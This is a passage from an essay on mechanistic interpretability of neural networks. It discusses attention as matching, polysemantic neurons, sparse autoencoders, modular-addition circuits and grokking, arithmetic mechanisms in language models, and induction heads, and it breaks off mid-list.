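If f is replaced by softmax, the formula for a feed-forward layer becomes the formula for attention. The difference is in where the keys and values come from. In a feed-forward layer they are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes them afresh from the text. The score between positions i and j is

qᵢ·kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)

The matrices W_Q and W_K determine what counts as a match, but both vectors being compared depend on the current text. So attention is matching, but not template matching in the strict sense, because neither vector is a stored pattern.

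An attention head can match on content, as when the query at "it" matches the key at "dog", or on position, regardless of the words. What it matches depends on the information its query and key matrices extract.

Here is how a head could always attend to the previous word. Suppose that the vector at each position includes a point on a circle, which moves by 30° from one position to the next. The query matrix turns this point back by 30° and the key matrix leaves it alone. The score between positions i and j is then cos(30° × (i − 1 − j)). For the query at position 5, the scores are:

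| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |

If the head multiplies these scores by 50 before the softmax, position 4 gets more than 99% of the attention, whatever word is there. The pattern repeats every 12 positions, so a longer text needs several circles that turn at different speeds.

A head can match grammatical roles in the same way. In "The keys to the cabinet", earlier layers might add a subject mark to the vector at "keys". A later head whose query matches that mark could then find the subject, whichever noun it is.

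Some attention heads in trained networks depend more on position than on content. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes heads in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that spread their attention over a wide range of positions and depend only weakly on the words there. Together, several of these heads give later neurons a rough summary of the surrounding text. One neuron uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English, which is a property of the whole passage.

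### Neurons with several meanings

The key-value account is easiest to apply if each neuron detects one recognisable thing, but many neurons, called *polysemantic*, seem to detect several. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small version of Google's Gemma 3 that responds to web-page styling code and conversational prose, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues' average of 3.6 patterns per key as further evidence, along with an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of those neurons, less than 2%, received an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity.

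A neuron always has a template in the mathematical sense, but the template may not correspond to any single thing in the world. Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for a cat's face and (0, 1) for the front of a car, and a neuron has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5. Each input alone gives an output of 0.5. The input that best matches the neuron's template is (1, 1), a cat's face and a car front together, which few photographs contain.

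A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents, and each one corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activity, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. For example, two gated neurons, whose outputs can be negative, could represent three features by three directions 120° apart:

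- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron changes its output for all three features, so its activity alone is hard to interpret. But a later neuron with weights (1, 0) gets a score of 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is present. ReLU removes the negative scores, so this neuron detects only A. The scheme works less well when features occur together. If A and B are both present, their detectors each get a score of only 0.5, and if all three are present, the directions cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

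If features are directions in activation space, the right unit for describing a layer is a pattern of activity across its neurons, not a single neuron. Later neurons take the dot product of such a pattern with their weights, so the computation is still template matching. The choice of unit affects only whether people can say what the templates represent.

To find the directions, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity by adding up a few directions from a large collection. If superposition is the main problem, these learned features should be much easier to interpret than neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this and found only a small advantage. In one test, a language model summarised what activated a feature and then used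 the summary to predict when the feature would be active on new text. These are the scores for a middle layer of two models, where 1 is perfect:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Neurons, keeping only the ten most active | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Neurons with random weights score fairly close to trained neurons, so a score of about 0.7 is poor evidence that a neuron has learned a meaningful pattern.

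One member of the team also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from the Gemma model, without being told where each came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues' students had found a pattern for every neuron. The results differ at least partly because the students were looking for any pattern shared by three of 25 fragments, and a neuron could have several such patterns.

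### Are neurons the right unit after all?

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Training may line features up with single neurons because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas a weighted sum can read any direction as easily as it reads one neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard test, about as few components as a sparse autoencoder required. They needed about a hundred times as many when they used the coordinates of the layer's output, after the values have been added together.

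They also varied the activity of a single neuron while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This shows that the neuron affects the answer, which a list of fragments that excite the neuron can't show.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether one examines its strong or weak responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest responses were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but their weaker responses were more mixed. They used *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation. In the later layers of many models, about half of the transcoder activity came from features that closely matched single neurons. Neurons did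 much worse than transcoder features at representing specific two-word phrases. A transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while a neuron in an ordinary model almost never did.

A neuron's output may be simpler than its input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although its inputs suggest that it mixes two unrelated topics. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

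In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes most of the seemingly arbitrary mixing to single neurons generalising across related patterns, with weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks making it worse. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. As evidence of sparsity, they report that switching off all but the strongest 8% or so of neurons in the parts of a model selected for each token raised its loss by only 2.9%.

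That figure came from one model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about twenty times as high. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a person following one prediction has more neurons to read in a larger model.

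The useful unit may also be a small group of neurons spread over several layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that are often important at the same time. After the word "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential". When the six neurons are switched off, its top choice is "crucial", which is wrong after "an".

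Switching off any one of the six neurons makes almost no difference, because the others compensate. The prediction also usually stays the same when every neuron in those layers is switched off except these six and four others that are active in most text.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, but only 10.3% of new texts had even one layer whose contribution a group could explain. A language model sorted many of the groups by function, classing 42% as completing common phrases and about 4% as retrieving information or computing something, including a few that do arithmetic. The search covered only neurons at the last position in the text and would have missed any computation that spans several positions, so these proportions don't describe the whole model.

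## Modular addition: one small network described at several levels

Researchers have so far explained only fragments of the computation in large language models, but they can explain almost all of the computation in some small networks trained on a single task. The task they have studied most is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. On a twelve-hour clock, n is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

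Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and 512 neurons on this task with n = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

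The network can't have done this by substituting fragments that had behaved alike. As in the multiplication table, no two numbers are interchangeable, so substitution covers only the training set.

### Neurons: waves around a circle

If you plot how strongly a neuron in such a network responds to each value of the first number, you get a wave. The number of full cycles between 0 and n is the wave's frequency, f. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a "simple neuron" that, before its non-linear function, computes

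cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

Here s and t are the values of the two numbers that activate the neuron most. Its outgoing weights also form a wave, raising or lowering the score of each possible answer k in proportion to cos(2πf(k − s − t)/n), which is highest when k = s + t.

The frequency determines which numbers the neuron responds to similarly. On the twelve-hour clock, a wave with f = 4 centred on 0 has the value 1 at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and −0.5 everywhere else. Those four numbers form a *coset*, a set whose members all leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, here 3. A wave with f = 5 centred on 0 has the value 1 at 0, 0.87 at 5 and 7, and 0.5 at 2 and 10, and is zero or negative elsewhere. The numbers with positive values can be reached in steps of 5 around the clock, in the order 2, 7, 0, 5, 10. McCracken and colleagues call a run like this an *approximate coset*,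 because its members are similar but not equivalent.

Such a neuron matches a template, as every neuron does, and it adds poorly. Suppose f = 1 and the neuron responds most strongly when both numbers are 0. Given 2 and 2, it is active, but it raises the score of 0 the most and lowers the score of 4, the right answer.

### How the waves fix the answer together

Here are three neurons with f = 1, given the input 9 + 5. They square their sums instead of using ReLU, which keeps the arithmetic short.

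| Preferred values | Sum for 9 and 5 | Squared | Answer it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.87 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | −0.87 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest total score, 0.75, even though none of the three neurons raises 2 more than it raises every other answer. The answers 1 and 3 each score 0.65, and 0 and 4 each score 0.38.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why this works in general. Write w for 2πf/n. A squaring neuron's contribution to answer k is proportional to

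cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − k)) + terms that depend on the neuron's preferred values]

The first term in the brackets is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so it adds up. The other terms differ from neuron to neuron, and they cancel if the preferred values are spread evenly around the circle, as they were in the networks that He, Wang and colleagues trained. Squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU. When the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring in a network trained with ReLU for n = 23, every answer was still correct. When they removed the non-linear function altogether, accuracy fell to 4%, which is what guessing would give.

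So all the neurons of one frequency together score each answer by cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), apart from a factor that is the same for every k. For 9 + 5 on the clock, this is cos(2πf(k − 14)/12):

| Answer k | 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 5, 11 | 6, 10 | 7, 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| f = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

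With f = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. With f = 5 alone, the top wrong answers also score 0.87, but they are not the same wrong answers as with f = 1. Adding the two waves gives the right answer a score of 2 and the best wrong answers a score of 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A sum of five waves, one at each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five made it slightly better.

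### Circuits: the clock and the pizza

A group of neurons with the same frequency, together with the weights that feed it, is a circuit. Researchers have described two ways such a circuit could combine the numbers. Both begin by placing each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa).

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

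cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives answer k the score cos(w(a + b − k)). This procedure, now known as the *clock*, has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies values by attention weights, both of which depend on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to do something else. They average the two points, which gives the midpoint

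cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies near 1, on the opposite side. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint's angle is only half the angle of the sum, and the network can double it by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. That takes absolute values but no multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the equality detector. The resulting score for answer k is

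|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − k))

Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the *pizza*, because the regions belonging to each answer look like slices. Unlike the clock procedure, it fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention always gave every position the same weight, both adding modulo 59. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. With three circles, it got 91.4% of the answers right and the standard network got all of them right. With nothing removed, both networks were always correct, although they computed the answers by different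 procedures.

The contrast may be less sharp than it first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same two networks and trained hundreds of new ones. In both designs, the first layer of neurons showed the flat disc of points that averaging produces. The group concludes that a pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their related summary, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, places pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both designs and clock-like terms in later layers and in the output, which would make pizza and clock stages of one computation.

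### The whole network: an approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The Chinese remainder theorem says that if n is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number below n can be recovered from its remainders on division by those factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13.

Waves can carry out this procedure. For 9 + 5 on the twelve-hour clock, the wave with f = 4 is highest at 2, 5, 8 and 11, the answers with the right remainder when divided by 3. The wave with f = 3 is highest at 2, 6 and 10, the answers with the right remainder when divided by 4. The only number in both sets is 2, which is the correct answer.

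The Chinese remainder theorem can't break addition modulo 113 into additions with smaller moduli, because 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks still use the same strategy, with approximate cosets in place of exact ones. Each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and the correct answer is the number that all these cosets share. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem and claim that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all implement it.

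They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds up m waves with frequencies chosen at random, so that the right answer scores m. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm. For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.16 the condition is simply m > ln n. For n = 113 that means five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found. Making n ten times as large adds only two or three. The proof approximates cosines in a way that is poor for large angles, and McCracken and colleagues call the numerical prediction a heuristic. The result also concerns how many frequencies are enough, so it doesn't explain why training should settle on that number.

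The main evidence comes from trained networks. As n rose from single digits into the thousands, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. When the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed clock-like terms. With n = 66, which has several factors, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

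Networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned vectors for the numbers are the one clear exception. They use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number of frequencies so much.

### Is the network-level description too general?

A description that fits all these networks could leave out what is interesting about each, and part of this one is nearly empty. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that any wave would satisfy the theorem. Their definition lets a run be long enough to include the whole clock. Saying that a neuron activates on an approximate coset therefore adds little to saying that its response is a wave.

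The claims about frequencies are more informative, because they could have been false. We would not expect a network that stored its answers separately to use about ln n frequencies, or to favor the ones that fit the factors of 66. The idea has also been useful for a related task, in which a network adds two lists of numbers position by position and keeps the remainders. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) identifies a multidimensional version of the theorem as the overall algorithm for that task.

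But the general description hides differences that matter for prediction. The pizza's score contains the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the right answer's lead over the others depends on how far apart the two numbers are. He, Wang and colleagues show that when squaring neurons cover all frequencies evenly, the scores also have false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at a + b. For 9 + 5 with n = 23, 14 would score highest, and 18 and 10 would tie for second. The clock formula produces no false peaks. Predicting which mistakes a damaged network will make therefore requires the circuit-level description.

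Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue for a single algorithm, but they also found such differences. They measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. By this measure, networks with standard attention differed strongly on average from networks with fixed attention, although the measure could not classify every individual network.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links. Programmers can implement that search with different data structures, but two correct implementations don't usually have different weaknesses, so the comparison seems right to me only for the procedure as a whole.

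In an appendix, they also assign the approximate theorem to Marr's question of what problem a system solves. But the problem is modular addition, and the theorem describes how the network solves it. The clock and the pizza also describe how, in more detail, so the theorem can be true of a network along with either of them.

### From memorising to generalising

The network began using waves only after some training. Early on, it correctly answered the pairs it had seen but did badly on the rest, and it started to get new pairs right only much later. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, which researchers call *grokking*, in 2022.

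Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two measurements. In the first, they kept only the five frequencies in the output that the finished network uses, and checked how well the network still performed. In the second, they removed only those five frequencies and checked the answers to the training pairs. Memorised answers should survive this removal because they are spread over many frequencies, but answers computed from the five waves should not.

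For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies did little harm. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss on both training pairs and new pairs barely changed, but its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that had been hampering the general one.

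Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks all the weights, seems to be the driving force. Solving the task with waves takes smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure. With such pressure and enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

The network had the same 512 neurons, connected in the same way, before and after the change, and each neuron matched a template throughout. But "it looks up the answer" became a less accurate description of the whole network over thousands of passes in which its answers did not reveal the change. A researcher who only tested new pairs would therefore have dated the change too late.

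Even the early network may not have been a lookup table in the strict sense, with independent entries. He, Wang and colleagues found that their memorising network, when trained on a + b, also got b + a right. Their design adds the vectors for the two numbers before the first layer, so both orders give that layer the same input, and changing one answer would change the other. They describe the memorised solution, in which each neuron still mixes many frequencies, as a distorted version of the later one.

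The finished network is much less like a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in its neurons' activity that carry the five waves, two for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Removing the directions impaired the network's addition as a whole, not just individual sums.

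## Circuits in language models: heuristics, copying and arithmetic

The small networks in the last section learned only modular addition, whereas a general language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind. Two groups studied how such models add and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One group found a large collection of rough rules and no algorithm, while the other found a method much like the clock algorithm.

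### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the smaller Llama model, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

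To find the circuit, they took activity from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched it into one attention head or one feed-forward layer at a time. In the smaller Llama model, 226 − 68 takes this route:

1. The first feed-forward layer processes the vectors at the two numbers and the minus sign.
2. A few attention heads copy information to the position of the equals sign. Each head copies from a single position.
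3. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network raise the score of 158. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity could read off the answer accurately only at this last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

They then checked how well this circuit works without the rest of the model, by replacing the activity of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. They measured the result as *faithfulness*:

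F = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s is the score of the right answer as a share of the highest score of any token, and s₀ is the same share when every component has its average activity. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, where 1 would match the full model, but this isn't the share of answers it got right. The test used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so it gives little evidence about the model's mistakes.

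In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raise the scores of those answers, which is consistent with the key-value account of neurons. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers and often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score.

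The neuron in layer 24 supports 31 possible results, so the model needs several other heuristics to single out 158, perhaps including one for answers ending in 8.

Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of the top neurons as heuristics of these types. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if its most activating prompts overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the heuristic picks out. They also defined the types themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

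Their causal tests are more convincing. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, because several types of heuristic support each answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that fit a given prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

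The prompts the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't seem to explain the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The heuristics built up gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas the waves in the modular addition network replaced memorised answers.

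### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They started with how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, part of the activity at a number's token grows steadily with the number, while other parts rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that moves steadily in one direction while circling in two others traces a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

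cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A good fit does not show that the model uses the helix. To test that, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in the activity for the right one, or various simplified versions of that activity. These are the largest increases in the score of the right answer at any layer:

| What they patched in | Increase in score |
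|---|---|
| The full activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine quantities with a simple mathematical form recovered most of the effect of a vector with thousands of entries. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not recover this effect, so the formula is probably not just flexible enough to fit anything.

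Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, mostly with the same four periods. Replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

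They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suggest that the model uses the clock's trigonometric identities for this step. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods the model uses together, especially in Llama, where the helix for a + b had a weaker effect.

### One mechanism or two?

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a third account in 2025. They traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths. One uses approximate values, such as "about 40" and "about 60", to produce a total of around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, so a model's explanation of its own arithmetic is poor evidence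 about its circuits.

This account comes from circuit tracing, a method that replaces a model's neurons with learned features and maps how those features influence one another. The interpretability company Goodfire has since tried the method on an already understood mechanism in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

The helix allows a similar division of labour. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer by how close it is to 95 on each circle, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the opposite side:

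| Period | 95 | 94 or 96 | 90 or 100 | 85 or 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The three short-period circles separate 95 from its neighbours but not from 85 or 105, because all three numbers end in 5. The long-period circle hardly separates 95 from 96 but does favour 95 over 85. So the short-period circles encode the last digit, and the long-period circle, along with the straight line, encodes the approximate size.

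Many of the heuristics could be the same waves described differently. A neuron that follows the wave of period 2 in the first number is active either only when that number is even or only when it is odd. A neuron that follows the wave of period 100 in the total, with a threshold, is active for a range of results. The match isn't perfect, because a neuron that used only that wave and responded to results from 150 to 180 would also respond to results from 50 to 80. Nikankin and colleagues argue that waves are only part of the explanation, since they found many other kinds of feature.

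The accounts differ over whether the network represents the sum before it produces the answer. The clock algorithm has an intermediate variable, a + b, that later neurons use. In an unordered bag of heuristics, each neuron could respond to the two original numbers and influence the answer separately.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by running GPT-J on 36 + 59 and, after layer 18, replacing the helix for 95 with the helix for 72 while leaving the helices for 36 and 59 unchanged. If the later neurons read the total, the model should answer 72, and the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled as heuristics should behave as they do for any other sum equal to 72. If those neurons read 36 and 59 separately, they should continue to support 95.

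Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching in the helix for a + b helps restore the right answer, and that the neurons from layer 19 onwards depend mainly on a + b. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by computing separate remainders on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and supports this by strengthening all the circles at once. A more specific test would move only the circles with short periods forward by one step. This should change the last digit but not the approximate total, turning 95 into 96.

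I think the evidence favours treating the heuristics and the helix as one mechanism described at two levels, at least when GPT-J adds two-digit numbers. Heuristic neurons in layers 14 to 18 may even build the helix for a + b, as neurons that each favoured the wrong answer did in the modular addition network. The evidence is weaker for other operations. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5 or did integer division, the helix recovered less of the effect than the nine directions of greatest variation did.

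A model that gets a fifth of its sums wrong isn't running an algorithm in the strict sense, but a noisy version of the clock algorithm would also make mistakes. The kind of mistake is more informative than the error rate. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) discusses a one-layer transformer, trained to add digit by digit, that fails when a carry runs through several columns, as in 77778 + 22222. This failure suggests that a specific step is missing from an otherwise sound procedure. The procedure also differs from both of those proposed for GPT-J, which processes 59 as one token rather than as a 5 and a 9.

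### Testing a heuristic against an exact rule

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested both kinds of explanation on the same models. They asked seven models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If r₁ and r₂ are the numerals and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger when this margin is positive:

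(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

In base-10 logarithms, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

To decide which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m, the exact rule converts both lengths to the same unit and compares them. A heuristic might just favour the larger numeral or the larger unit. These two heuristics conflict here, because 110 is the larger numeral and the metre is the larger unit. Neither can distinguish this question from "130 cm or 1.2 m?", where the numerals and units compare in the same way but the correct answer is different.

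The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. That alone doesn't rule out the exact rule, because a system that converted the units with a little noise would also make more errors on close comparisons. So Sasaki and colleagues checked which quantities best predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. For metric lengths, they fitted weighted sums of different cues to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba. The table gives the share of the variation in its preferences on new examples that each set of cues explained. In a close comparison, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

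| Cues | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In the close cases, the two crude cues predict the model's preferences far better than the exact rule does, including when the model is wrong. The figure of 0.02 understates a little how well the exact rule predicts them, because a weighted sum can't represent a sharp switch at zero. Sasaki and colleagues report that their main result also held when they used curved functions and small neural networks.

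They also used a learned method to find the part of the model's activity that corresponds to a proposed variable, then replaced that part with activity from another question. The answers changed as predicted more often when the proposed variables were the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units than when they were the two converted lengths.

This second result is weaker evidence for heuristics than it looks. The two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that computed both precisely would always be right. The intervention suggests that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units before combining the results, but it doesn't show that these comparisons are crude. Evidence for that comes from the first test, where knowing only which numeral and which unit was larger gave better predictions than knowing by how much.

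### Induction heads: copying what came next

While the heuristics in these circuits depend on particular numbers and units, other circuits match patterns regardless of content. The best-known example is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the same text. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the predicted probability that B comes next.

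Suppose a story introduces a character named Zorvane Pell, with one token for each name, and later mentions "Zorvane" again. The circuit predicts "Pell" in three steps:

1. At the first "Pell", a head in an early layer attends to the previous position and adds the information that the previous token was "Zorvane".
2. At the second "Zorvane", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this information. It therefore attends to "Pell", the token that followed "Zorvane" last time.
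3. The later head copies "Pell" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

The network needs no stored information about either name, because its weights specify how to find any repeated token. An ideal induction head works for any tokens A and B in the vocabulary.

The head matches patterns in an obvious sense, since it compares a query with keys, but it is not content-sensitive. It performs a kind of lookup in the text the model is reading, rather than in the model's memory of its training data. If you change "Pell" to "Quist" in the first mention, the head will predict "Quist".

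An induction head needs a literal repetition. In the sequence "cat dog cat, red sun", the next word should be "red", but "sun" has not appeared before, so the head has nothing to copy. To continue the sequence, a model must detect that both groups of words have the form ABA.

### Heads that respond to ABA and ABB

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a form, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to finish a third. The tokens were random, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

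They propose that it works in three stages:

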